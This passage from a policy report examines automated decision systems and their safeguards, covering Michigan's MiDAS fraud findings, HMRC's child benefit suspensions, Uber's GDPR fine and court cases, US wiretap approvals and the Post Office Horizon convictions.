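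The commission's most useful recommendation for raising the correction rate was for the tribunal to publish first-tier rulings with significant legal conclusions, and for agencies to bring such rulings to senior officials' attention. A new tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024, and its founding act requires it to publish such decisions. Publication would have let the second student cite the first student's victory. It would not have helped people who never appealed, because the government would have had to reopen their cases itself.

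### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency made much the same mistake with averages and accused people of fraud as a result. Its computer system, MiDAS, compared claimants' declarations with employers' reports and issued a fraud finding when they did not match. Michigan Public (2015) reported that the agency established over 26,000 fraud cases in 2014, more than five times the yearly average. The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, on top of repayment, so someone accused of taking $1,000 too much owed $5,000 before interest.

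According to Government Technology, the system ran without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015 and covered cases going back to 2007. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports the state auditor's finding that many of the accused could not appeal in time because the agency had not notified them properly in 2014. Nobody has published a figure for n.

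The agency also sent some of the computer's cases to an investigator before making a finding, so Michigan offers a rare test of human involvement outside the laboratory. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives the results of a review of every unappealed fraud finding.

| How the agency reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Reversed | Approximate number reversed |
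|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

Many accounts put MiDAS's error rate at 93%. That figure comes from an earlier, partial review in which the agency overturned 20,965 of 22,427 computer-only findings (Associated Press, 2017). The 85% figure is better because it covers all the unappealed cases.

The 44% matters more, because a ban on fully automated decisions would not have affected those findings. An investigator had reviewed each one, and the agency still had to withdraw nearly half. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), released when the agency was about halfway through these cases, explains why. In 72% of the reversals, the original finding was based on wages averaged over a quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed.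 The investigators had evidently followed the same rule as the computer. An employer's week-by-week record could have protected a claimant from this error, but a careful reading of the file would not have.

If the 72% held for the second half of the review, the reversal rate without those cases would have been about 18%. That would have been much better, but nearly one accusation in five would still have been false. Another 15% of reversals happened because staff managed to contact the claimant and learned something new, which they could have tried to do before accusing her.

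In most of these reversals, the claimant had received money she was not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. A mismatch between two databases can reveal an overpayment, but not the intent that would make it fraud. The agency also reversed findings based on averaging unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which employers often failed to do. The review therefore shows that the agency had lacked the proof it needed, though some of the people it cleared may have been guilty.

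Human involvement reduced the damage. If investigators had handled the 40,195 computer-only cases and been wrong in 44% of them, there would have been about 16,500 fewer false findings, but around 27,600 would have remained. The agency did not choose cases for investigation at random, so the two groups may have differed, but the gap between the 85% and 44% error rates is too large to dismiss.

Appeals corrected fewer false findings. The agency counted 4,955 cases it had resolved through appeals, about 7% of all fraud findings. That share is roughly n times c, and the two can't be separated because the record does not distinguish people who never learned of the accusation from people who knew and did not appeal. If all those appellants were innocent and won, appeals corrected about 10% of the false findings. But judges reversed or changed only 41% of the agency's decisions of all kinds in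 the year to September 2016, and at that rate appeals would have corrected about 4%.

The counts of appeals are unreliable, though. FOX 17 (2015) reported that the agency pulled 8,500 cases back from the hearings queue, more than the 4,955 it later gave for all appeals, so the share of people who appealed may have been closer to 20%. Staff had by then reviewed 7,328 of the 8,500 and upheld only 582. So r was very high for people in the queue whose cases someone reviewed again.

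The agency ended MiDAS's computer-only fraud findings in August 2015, after press reports of "robo-fraud", mounting appeals and federal scrutiny. None of these alone clearly caused the change. A federal lawsuit then secured it. Under the agreement described in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), trained staff review every potential fraud case, the agency sends findings by post as well as email, and it delays collection while an appeal is pending. These terms address the problems with notice and review and the harm done while people wait for a decision, but staff can still reach wrong findings if the rule they apply is wrong.

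In a separate case, the accused won a $20 million settlement after waiting nearly nine years, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). As in Australia, the safeguards were weak from the system's first months.

### The child benefit suspensions

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, most of whom must live in the UK to qualify. In August 2025 it began a large search for parents who had moved abroad. The Home Office matched claimants against airline passenger data and sent HMRC the names of those who seemed to have left and not come back. HMRC immediately stopped their payments and wrote to ask them for proof of residence within a month. By October it had done this to 23,794 claimants, according to *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office,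 Parliament's spending watchdog.

The data recorded that someone was due to travel, even if they stayed at home. One family booked a trip to Portugal in October 2023, cancelled it because of a serious illness, and received a letter two years later (The Detail, *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands*). Another family lost Child Benefit over a five-day holiday in Vienna, although they had flown both ways through Heathrow (The Detail, *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*). Child Benefit usually stops after eight weeks abroad (Civil Service World, *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*).

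People who flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin also appeared never to have returned. HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), reported in a letter to the House of Commons Treasury Committee that 744 of the 826 claimants in the final count for Northern Ireland, or 90%, had been eligible all along.

By late July 2026, HMRC had closed about 23,700 cases across the UK and found 14,400 of the claimants eligible, so it had wrongly suspended about 61% of them. The true share could be lower, because HMRC let people confirm eligibility by phone without documents, and some may not have told the truth. It could also be higher, because HMRC ended the benefit of anyone who did not respond, so the 9,300 counted as ineligible may include eligible parents who ignored the letter or gave up on the form.

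The form gave parents good reason to give up. HMRC sent parents who had travelled to the European Economic Area, probably the majority, a 14-page letter with 73 questions. It had not tested the form or consulted its own customer service specialists.

### How fast HMRC put it right

Calls from claimants rose sharply in October, and around mid-month HMRC realised something was wrong. The Detail and the Guardian exposed the suspensions, and MPs and the Treasury Committee demanded answers. By the end of October HMRC had stopped opening new cases. It checked its payroll records for signs that suspended parents still worked in the UK, and reinstated 5,327 of them without waiting for a form.

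HMRC had confirmed 2,500 of the eligible claimants by the end of October, 10,800 by the end of November and 12,800 by the end of December. About 1,300 were still waiting at the end of January. At current rates, a parent with two children loses about £45 a week, so a two-month suspension withholds nearly £400. HMRC paid the arrears, but it could not tell the auditors how long reinstatement took on average. By April it had paid a total of £3,200 in compensation to 51 people.

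This is a far higher correction rate than in Australia or Michigan. Even if a third of the 9,300 "ineligible" claimants were really eligible parents who failed to respond, HMRC would have corrected over 80% of its mistakes. One reason is that n was close to 1, at least for knowing that something had happened, because a missing payment alerts a parent who overlooked the letter. The other is that HMRC made more than a third of the corrections by searching its own records, without parents having to challenge the decision. For the rest, c is hard to estimate because nobody counted the eligible parents who didn't respond.

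The safeguard that failed here had worked better before and had clearly eroded. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff checked payroll records before HMRC contacted anyone. For the full exercise, HMRC could not get those staff in time and used temporary workers instead. It judged the check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. HMRC made this decision at a workshop in May 2025, and no senior official had to approve it. The Home Office also searched five years of travel data instead of 12 months, which HMRC had not planned and noticed only after the exercise had begun.

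The European-style ban, still in force in Britain that autumn, did not help either. HMRC told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making, because staff carried out each suspension manually and followed guidance. Lack of time need not have been the problem, since at five minutes a case, about 12 people could have handled the 5,240 enquiries of the busiest week. But without the payroll check, staff had little besides the travel data to judge whether a parent had moved abroad. It is doubtful that their involvement was meaningful under the ICO's draft criteria. No court or regulator has ruled on the point, and an organisation that says its staff make the decisions does not have to prove it until someone asks.

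### The same data with a better process

Robodebt and MiDAS are notorious because they failed on a scale that led to inquiries and court cases, so a list of such scandals cannot show how often automated benefit systems go wrong. The fairest available comparison is with HMRC's earlier and later versions of the same exercise, which used the same kind of data for the same benefit.

| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 | Relaunch, March to July 2026 |
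|---|---|---|---|
| Enquiries opened | 3,656 | 23,794 | About 4,100 |
| Payroll check before contact | Yes | No | Yes |
| When payments stop | At once | At once | After a month without a reply |
| Eligible claimants among closed cases | 39% | 61% | Just over half |

Of the systems described here, HMRC's relaunched one comes closest to working. HMRC added ferry and Channel Tunnel records, excluded people in Northern Ireland who travel to the Republic, cut the initial form to 15 questions at most and let parents send evidence online. While volumes were low, a separate team checked every case.

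The travel data still flag the wrong people about half the time. Marks reports only about 650 closed cases, and the proportion will probably improve, because ineligible cases took longest to close in the first rollout. The biggest change is that a mistake now does less harm. An eligible parent who answers within the month keeps her money throughout, so she faces only a form and some worry. The safeguard now comes before the harm, as human involvement does under a ban, but HMRC does not have to investigate every family thoroughly.

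Parents who do not respond can still lose their payments, which HMRC suspends after the first month and normally ends after the second. HMRC followed up with calls and texts during the early months of the relaunch, which should have reached some of these parents.

The pilot shows why the absence of scandal is not proof of success. HMRC stopped the payments of 1,411 eligible families in 2024 and concluded that the pilot had exceeded its objectives. It had done so as a way to catch overpayments, since 61% of the enquiries found an ineligible claimant, compared with 50% in HMRC's other child benefit checks. But HMRC did not measure what the process was like for the other 39%. Many benefit systems that nobody has investigated may have similar figures.

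The relaunch is also untested at the volume at which the first rollout failed. HMRC began with 50 new cases a week, about a hundredth of its busiest week in 2025, and is now expanding. Marks expects the exercise to save less than the £350 million HMRC first estimated, and HMRC is working with the Home Office on ways to recover some of the difference, including a longer search period. As the numbers grow, HMRC will need enough experienced staff for the payroll checks, which it dropped in 2025 because it was short of those staff.

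## Enforcement by regulators and courts

No court or data protection regulator has examined whether HMRC's staff really made the decisions to suspend those parents' benefits. Uber drivers who lost their accounts did get a similar question examined, but it took years.

### The Uber fine

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to the French regulator, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers, according to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The CNIL passed the complaint to the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. The AP began investigating in April 2021, according to Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million*. It fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million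 in July 2024 for sending their data to the United States. On 17 August 2026 it fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions.

This last fine covers the years 2018 to 2022. Uber's software suspended drivers it suspected of fraud, such as taking needless detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they did not intend to complete. It also suspended drivers with low customer ratings, and closed their accounts permanently if the ratings stayed low. The AP found what the CNIL called a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions, and considered them significant because a blocked driver cannot earn money through Uber. It also found that Uber had told drivers too little. According to Newman (2026), in *Uber fined 825m by Dutch privacy watchdog over driver account deactivations*, a spokesman said this had kept drivers from understanding and challenging the decisions.

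Uber called the fine disproportionate. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber argues that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it never automated permanent account closures, and that drivers could dispute a suspension. It also says that few drivers were affected, with 126 deactivated across Europe for low ratings in 2021.

Letting drivers dispute a suspension does not satisfy a ban on automated decisions, which requires a human to be involved before the decision unless an exception applies. The figure of 126 may hurt Uber's case. If Uber argued that automation was necessary for its contracts with drivers, the AP could reply that checking 126 accounts for half an hour each would take 63 hours a year across Europe. The Austrian credit checker that won this argument had at least 6,000 applications a month. Fraud suspensions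 may have been far more common, but according to PPC Land, the AP has not published the number of drivers affected.

The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover of €44.5 billion, against a legal maximum of 4%. The delay raised the maximum fine, because Uber's turnover was only about €30 billion in 2022, when the conduct ended.

Uber has appealed the fine, and there was no final ruling by 8 October, the date of the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber is also still contesting its fines from 2023 and 2024. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines annulled or under challenge, so it is far from certain that Uber will pay the full sum.

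### Four judgments in Amsterdam

Drivers from Britain and Portugal took Uber to court. On 24 February 2021 the Amsterdam District Court declared that Uber had deactivated a group of drivers by automated means alone, according to Zwenneblog (2022). UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports that the court ordered Uber to reinstate them. It was a default judgment because Uber had not defended the case.

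In March, weeks after finding that Uber had deactivated drivers automatically, the same court found that its deactivations of other drivers were not automated. Uber said that its Operational Risk team had made the decisions after the software flagged possible fraud. The drivers did not contest this, and Dutch civil courts treat an uncontested statement as proven (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021, *The Ola & Uber judgments*). The court did not test what Uber's staff actually did in either case.

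In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined whether Uber's employees had meaningfully reviewed fraud accusations against four drivers. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, software applied dozens of rules to flag suspicious behaviour, and two employees then had to weigh other facts before confirming fraud. For three of the drivers, Uber could not explain how these employees had influenced the result, and the court saw no sign that anyone had contacted the drivers. Uber also gave no examples or numbers of other drivers the team had spoken to before a final decision, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The court held that Uber had not shown the reviews to be "much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted by the barristers' chambers Fountain Court, 2023).

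The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which the court took as sufficient evidence that a human had really been involved. The presumption is sensible, but a firm could exploit it by deciding the outcome first and then holding a five-minute call.

The court also ruled that Uber owed an explanation only for fully automated decisions. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, Metikoš (2023) regrets this, because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a human ultimately makes. He prefers the approach of the Austrian regulator, which in 2020 ordered an explanation of a decision that was not fully automated.

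The drivers won their case but still did not get their explanation. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had told two of them only about the human review that the appeal judges had already dismissed as symbolic. By then Uber owed them €584,000 in penalties, and the sum was growing by €4,000 a day, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, a statement by the drivers' union ADCU. The judge thought Uber might be withholding information deliberately to protect its business model.

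### The same deactivations under British law

Suppose Uber ran the 2018 software on British drivers in December 2026. Most of what the AP punished could now be lawful.

| Automated decision | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension for suspected fraud | Unlawful, according to the AP | Lawful with the four safeguards |
| Suspension for low ratings | Unlawful, according to the AP | Lawful with the four safeguards |
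| Permanent closure for low ratings | Unlawful, according to the AP | Lawful with the four safeguards |
| Closure after a failed face check | Unlawful without explicit consent or a public-interest law | Unlawful unless one of the narrow conditions for sensitive data applies |

The last row was not part of the Dutch case. It is there because software that identifies drivers from selfies uses biometric data, which both laws treat as sensitive.

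For the other three, Uber could probably rely on its ordinary legitimate interests, but not on the "recognised" ones that cover crime prevention. It would then have to give each driver the four safeguards.

British law would not oblige Uber to warn the driver first or to restore his account while he waits for the review. If the software suspends him for four days, he may get his review weeks after the suspension has ended. The reviewer can find that he did nothing wrong but need not compensate him for the lost income. The safeguards suit permanent closures better. A driver who lost his account because passengers confused him with someone else and rated him poorly has time to prove the mistake, and can still benefit from getting his account back.

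To punish Uber, the ICO would have to show that no human was meaningfully involved, and then that a safeguard was missing or inadequate. The AP found that Uber gave drivers too little information, so the second step looks easy. *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026), a statement by PersonalData.IO, the Swiss association that helped the French drivers, says that the drivers had no warning or opportunity to appeal.

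Uber's old practice would therefore probably be unlawful in Britain as well. To comply in the EU, Uber needs a human to examine each case before the driver loses his income, unless an exception applies. In Britain, it could keep the software and comply by writing better notices and staffing an appeals desk.

British drivers may still have some protection under the European ban. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the summary of a collective action against Uber in Amsterdam, includes them in its claim under Article 22. WIE International argues that the GDPR applies because Uber's European company is established in the Netherlands. If the court agrees, Uber will have to comply with both the GDPR and the looser British law for its British drivers, while a purely British rival will have to comply only with the British law.

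### Other cases under Article 22

Few GDPR fines concern automated decisions. Enforcement Tracker, a public list, contains 3,039 GDPR fines in all. Six of the best-known fines involving automated decisions are below.

| Date | Authority | Company | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | Italy | Foodinho, owned by the delivery firm Glovo | €2.6 million |
| July 2021 | Italy | Deliveroo | €2.5 million |
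| May 2023 | Berlin | A bank | €300,000 |
| November 2024 | Italy | Foodinho | €5 million |
| September 2025 | Hamburg | A finance company | €492,000 |
| August 2026 | Netherlands | Uber | €824.99 million |

Uber's fine is about 76 times the other five combined, and it also differs in kind. In the Italian and German cases, the authorities mainly objected to missing safeguards and explanations rather than to automation itself. So even under a ban, much of the enforcement has been the kind a safeguard regime requires.

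Foodinho and Deliveroo used software to score riders or allocate work to them. In 2021 the Italian authority, the Garante, found that neither company had proper procedures for riders to obtain human intervention or contest a decision, and it fined Foodinho €2.6 million. In October 2022 Sebastian Galassi, a rider for Foodinho's parent company, Glovo, died in a road accident in Florence while making a delivery. The company then sent him an automatic message saying it had deactivated his account for breaking its terms. The Garante opened a new investigation, which covered more than 35,000 riders and led to the fine of November 2024. It found that the standard messages still did not tell riders how to contest a deactivation.

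A Berlin bank's algorithm rejected a credit card application from a customer with a high regular income and a good SCHUFA credit score. When he asked why, the bank gave him only general information about its scoring. The Hamburg company also rejected several customers with good credit standing and did not adequately explain its decisions when they asked. The regulators reduced both fines because the companies had cooperated.

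Regulators can also order a company to change its practice, which may matter more than a modest fine. PPC Land lists three such cases within a year. The Austrian authority ruled against automated credit scoring in September 2025, a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual scores that November, and a Berlin court in August 2026 upheld an order against a solar firm that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes. Enforcement has clearly picked up after two decades in which courts rarely considered the rule.

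Britain has seen little comparable enforcement. The ICO is not known to have fined anyone for breaching Article 22 or the rules that replaced it in Britain in February 2026. It has preferred audits and advice. In November 2024 it published the results of its audits of companies that supply AI recruitment tools, to which it had made almost 300 recommendations. Its 2026 inquiry into employers that use such tools found superficial reviews and vague notices that could breach the law. Advice may be the right response to a firm that has misunderstood a new rule, but the ICO warned about nominal review as early as 2019, and employers that ignored the warning have so far faced no known fines.

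### What a regulator has to prove

The cases only partly support the claim that a ban is easier to enforce than a safeguard regime.

| What the regulator must show | Evidence that could show it | Regime |
|---|---|---|
| No human took part | Logs in which the software closes the account before anyone opens the file | Both |
| A human took part only nominally | Time spent per case, records of overrides and of contact with the person | Both |
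| No exception applies | The number of decisions and the cost of making them by hand | Ban |
| The notice is unusable | The standard message | Safeguards |
| Reviews do not correct errors | A sample of cases that someone has decided again | Safeguards |

A ban is simple to enforce when the software acts alone, as the AP found it did at Uber. But if the firm says its staff approve each decision, the regulator needs evidence about the quality of their work, just as it would under procedural safeguards. The appeal judges in 2023 had to consider what two employees did with each driver's file. The ICO would face the same task in Britain if a firm denied automating its decisions.

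The courts have eased the burden on claimants by expecting the firm to supply the evidence. The drivers could not know what happened inside Uber, and they won because Uber produced no convincing evidence. A firm that wants to avoid a ban therefore has good reason to keep records, although it may keep them mainly for use in court.

Some failures of safeguards are as easy to prove as the absence of human involvement. Foodinho sent its riders standard notices, so the Garante could judge thousands of them by reading one.

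The quality of reviews is much harder to establish, especially when there are few decisions. Suppose 5% of a platform's deactivations are wrong, 80% of the wrongly deactivated drivers get a usable notice, and 10% of those challenge the decision, as in the earlier lending example. The table shows how many challenges from wrongly deactivated drivers a regulator could examine. The last column gives the margin of error if reviewers uphold 60% of these challenges.

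| Deactivations a year | Wrong | Challenged | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 | 6 | Fewer than 1 | Nothing to measure |
| 10,000 | 500 | 40 | 15 points either way |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 400 | 5 points either way |

With 40 challenges, the regulator could not tell whether a platform's reviewers correct 60% of errors or 50%. It would also have to work out which deactivations were wrong. This favours a ban on automating rare and grave decisions, such as Uber's permanent closures, because human review of these costs a platform little and a regulator cannot measure how well the safeguards work. Safeguards are better suited to a lender with 100,000 refusals a year, because human decisions are expensive at that volume and there are enough challenges to judge the reviews.

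The 2025 act gives the ICO new powers to call a firm's staff in for interviews and to require the firm to commission a report from an approved expert. The ICO could, for example, have an expert decide 500 refused cases again, and could ask the firm's reviewers how they had reached their own conclusions.

### What a breach costs

| Law | Who can impose or seek a penalty | Maximum penalty | Can the person sue under the law? |
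|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | National regulators | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Yes |
| UK GDPR | ICO | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Yes |
| Colorado's act | Attorney general | $20,000 per violation | No |
| California's SB 947 | State officials | $500 per violation | No |

If a company wrongly denied 126 people their rights, and each case counted as one violation, Colorado could seek up to $2.5 million and California $63,000 under SB 947. Matching the AP's $966 million fine would take more than 48,000 violations in Colorado or 1.9 million under SB 947. SB 947 covers only employees, so it would not protect Uber drivers.

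A small penalty can still deter if it costs more than compliance and the firm expects to pay it. Suppose a manager who costs $50 an hour needs four hours to investigate a dismissal properly. Skipping the investigation saves $200 and risks a $500 penalty, so it saves the firm money on average unless the chance of a penalty is above 40%. Few labour regulators catch close to that share of violations. The risk that the state will order the worker reinstated probably deters employers more than the $500 penalty does.

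At the same cost of compliance, Colorado's $20,000 penalty would deter almost any firm, since a 1% chance of paying it would be enough. But under the 60-day cure period, a company that waits to be caught and then complies pays nothing for a first offence, unless it broke the law knowingly. The cure period helps honest firms that misread an unfamiliar rule, but it also removes most of the reason to comply before anyone complains.

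European fines can be enormous, but they are rare. PPC Land reports that the Dutch data protection authority imposed fines in only 0.03% of its cases between 2018 and 2023. A company the size of Uber still has to take a maximum fine of 4% of turnover seriously, but a small letting agent can assume it will never be investigated.

### Claims by drivers

If the AP's fine survives the appeal, the money will go to the Dutch state. The drivers must claim compensation separately, and Sterling reports that PersonalData.IO is preparing a class action for them. So far, the two drivers who won €584,000 in court penalties have gained more than all the other drivers have from €825 million in fines.

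*Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (Richardson, 2026) reports that the foundation Worker Info Exchange International filed a larger claim, a collective action over pay, in September 2026 for drivers in seven countries, including Britain. The foundation argues that Uber breaches Article 22 when its software sets drivers' pay and decides who gets which ride. Economists at the consultancy Oxera estimated the losses from records that drivers had obtained from Uber. In the British data, two thirds of drivers lost an average of £5,337 a year. A driver who lost that much every year since December 2020 could claim about £30,000. The estimate is provisional and comes from the claimants' side, and drivers who ask for their records may well be those who have lost most.

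The foundation has one advantage over the drivers who sued in 2021, because it can cite a later appeal ruling. The district court held that those drivers had not shown that ride matching affected them significantly. On appeal in 2023, the judges accepted that assigning rides and calculating prices were automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands*.

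The drivers' foundation could still face a long wait. The law firm CMS notes that a Dutch collective action against TikTok, begun in 2021, had not reached the merits even after an appeal on preliminary questions. Houthoff's *Supreme Court rules on jurisdiction, representativeness and similarity* (2026) explains that the Dutch Supreme Court has since ruled, in a privacy case against Oracle and Salesforce, that the appeal judges were too lenient in deciding whether the claimant organisation represented enough people. The drivers' foundation may have to meet a stricter test as a result.

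In Britain, a driver can sue for compensation if a firm withholds the safeguards and he suffers a loss, but few people will risk legal costs over a week's suspension. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court rejected a claim brought against Google on behalf of everyone affected, because each person's damage has to be proved. The ruling made such collective claims very hard to bring. British workers therefore depend more on the Information Commissioner's Office than Dutch workers do on the Dutch data protection authority.

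A safeguard can also go unenforced for years, as may have happened in California. Proposition 22, which voters passed in 2020, requires ride-hailing companies to give deactivated drivers an appeals process. Rideshare Drivers United, which represents about 20,000 drivers, sued Uber in April 2026, alleging that the company had ignored this requirement, according to Wallace (2026), in *USA*. If the allegation is true, drivers went more than five years without the appeals required by law.

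### Inspections in 2027

European regulators plan a joint action on automated recruitment for 2027. National authorities choose whether to join such actions. Those that do examine the same subject in the same year, usually starting by sending organisations a common questionnaire, and can then open formal investigations. In the 2024 action, on people's right to see their own data, 32 authorities collected answers from well over 1,000 organisations.

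Recruitment is a good choice because rejected applicants seldom know enough to make the kind of complaints the Uber case depended on. But a questionnaire will miss employers who don't realise that their software rejects applicants without human review, because they will answer in good faith that a recruiter makes every decision. The authorities would also need to ask for logs to find these employers, starting with how many rejected CVs nobody opened.

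## Three comparable changes in other fields

The British safeguards are too new to show how well they will last, so this section compares them with older changes to the law on wiretapping by American police, computer evidence in the courts of England and Wales, and driverless cars. In each case, the law forbade something or allowed it only on a strict condition, a procedure then replaced that barrier, and public records cover what happened next.

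The three cases show in detail how a safeguard works or fails once a barrier is removed. They are too few to estimate a rate, such as the share of safeguards that erode. They are also not a random sample, since the rule on computer evidence is well known mainly because of the disaster that followed its repeal.

### Wiretaps by court order

In 1934 the US Congress made it illegal to intercept a phone call or telegram and divulge its contents without the sender's permission. The Supreme Court held in 1937 that this applied to federal agents too, so prosecutors could not use the agents' wiretaps as evidence in federal courts. But the Justice Department maintained that listening was still legal as long as nobody outside the government learned what the agents heard, and the agents kept wiretapping.

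Title III of a 1968 crime act replaced the ban on wiretapping with a system of court orders. Investigators need a senior prosecutor's approval before they apply for an order. They must then show a judge that someone is probably committing one of the crimes the act lists, and explain why ordinary methods have failed or would fail. An order lasts up to 30 days, and the judge can extend it. The judge hears only the government's side, because warning the target would defeat the purpose, but the statute (text on Justia) lets the judge demand more evidence or change the order before granting it. The target normally gets notice within 90 days after the wiretap ends and can ask a court to exclude the recordings.

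The law also requires the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts to publish how many wiretap orders judges grant and refuse each year, excluding those for foreign intelligence. EPIC's *Title III Wiretap Orders* collects the figures up to 2018.

| Period | Orders granted | Applications refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–1979 | 7,470 | 19 | 1 in 394 |
| 1980–1999 | 17,741 | 12 | 1 in 1,479 |
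| 2000–2018 | 47,795 | 13 | 1 in 3,678 |
| Whole period | 73,006 | 44 | 1 in 1,660 |

Judges granted 301 wiretap orders in 1969, the first full year, and 4,148 in 2015, the most in any year. The total had fallen 58% by 2025, to 1,735, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*. Much of the latest drop came from the Drug Enforcement Administration, whose orders fell from 1,157 in 2024 to 416 after it cleared a backlog.

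### What 44 refusals mean

The published figures don't show whether the judges approved weak applications, because the number of applications that were too weak to grant is unknown. If it was 5% of the total, or about 3,650, the judges caught roughly one in 83 of them, but if it was only 44, they caught them all.

Most applications are probably strong. A prosecutor has already vetted each one, and a wiretap costs $92,963 on average, so police have little reason to apply on a hunch. Wiretaps that ended in 2025 had led to 5,633 arrests by the end of the year, though an arrest doesn't prove that the judge was right to allow the wiretap. A judge may also improve an application by asking the prosecutor for more evidence or narrowing the order, neither of which counts as a refusal.

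The trend is more worrying than the total. Refusals became about nine times rarer between the first period and the last, while the yearly number of applications rose steeply. Judges may have grown used to approving applications, which would mean the safeguard had eroded, or prosecutors may have learned what judges want. To find out, someone would have to have other judges review a random sample of old applications and count the refusals, much as the American health inspectors did with insurance denials.

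The reporting is also incomplete. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, prosecutors supplied no data on 329 of the orders (19%) in 2025 and 558 the year before. Some delay their reports to protect ongoing investigations.

Money and technology may restrain the police more than judges do. Investigators encountered encryption in 525 wiretaps in 2025 and could not read the messages in 486 of them. Police can also obtain stored messages and location data under other laws. The wiretap figures exclude those requests, so a fall in wiretaps does not necessarily mean a fall in surveillance.

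### Computer evidence and the Post Office

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who used a computer record as evidence in a criminal trial to prove that the computer had been working properly. In practice this requirement was not hard to meet. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills had worked. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, thought the requirement served no useful purpose, and Parliament repealed it in the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999. SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025) traces the present rule to that Act.

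Since the repeal took effect in 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. If the defendant shows that the software may have malfunctioned, the prosecution has to prove that it worked, as EWI's *Call for evidence use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* explains. The repeal moved the burden of raising the issue from the prosecution to the defendant, who does not have the computer.

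The Post Office relied on computer evidence to prosecute its subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run local branches. Subpostmasters had to make up any shortfall in their accounts, and Fujitsu's accounting system, Horizon, showed shortfalls that did not exist. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) says courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015. There were 90 convictions in the previous 11 years, most of them after Horizon was first used in 1996.

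Suppose Horizon shows that a branch is £10,000 short, and the subpostmaster knows she has taken nothing. To rebut the presumption, she has to point to a fault. Her screen shows the balance but not the reason for it. Fujitsu keeps the list of known bugs and the records of changes its staff have made remotely. Such changes did happen. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer, told the House of Lords that Fujitsu had an office that altered subpostmasters' balances (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom contributions*). If she calls the helpline, she may be told, as many subpostmasters were, that nobody else has this problem. Because she has no fault to show the court, the shortfall becomes evidence of theft.

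Many subpostmasters pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a charge of theft, and no court examined Horizon in those cases. Others contested the charges and were convicted. Probable Futures, a research project led by Northumbria University, concluded that subpostmasters had been unable to rebut the presumption that the computer was working correctly, and that the burden of proof should fall on prosecutors and software developers.

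In the formula, n was close to 1 for anyone the Post Office prosecuted, because defendants know they are on trial. Many had lawyers, and all had a right to contest the evidence, but their challenges failed because r depended on records the other side held.

The presumption was only one of the causes. Prosecutors already had a duty to hand over material that undermined their case. But the Post Office was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor, so it had a strong incentive not to look for such material.

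Section 69 probably would not have prevented the convictions either. If a store detective could vouch for a till, a Fujitsu employee could have vouched for Horizon. A Fujitsu engineer did testify for the prosecution at the 2010 trial of Seema Misra, who went to prison. Section 69 would not have helped anyone who pleaded guilty. Its main benefit would have been to let every defendant who went to trial question a named witness without first having to find a fault in Horizon.

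### How the convictions fell

Subpostmasters who challenged Horizon individually rarely succeeded, but 555 who pooled their claims won with the same arguments. In 2019, the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. The group had obtained Fujitsu's error records, which no single defendant had managed to use effectively. Lord Beamish told peers in March 2026 that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money on its defence.

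Parliament then quashed the convictions by statute in May 2024, including those of people who had never appealed. This was a large-scale compulsory reopening of cases, and like the Robodebt refunds, it came years after people had lost their money. In the Lords, Arbuthnot was still asking whether Fujitsu had paid or might pay anything to taxpayers or the subpostmasters.

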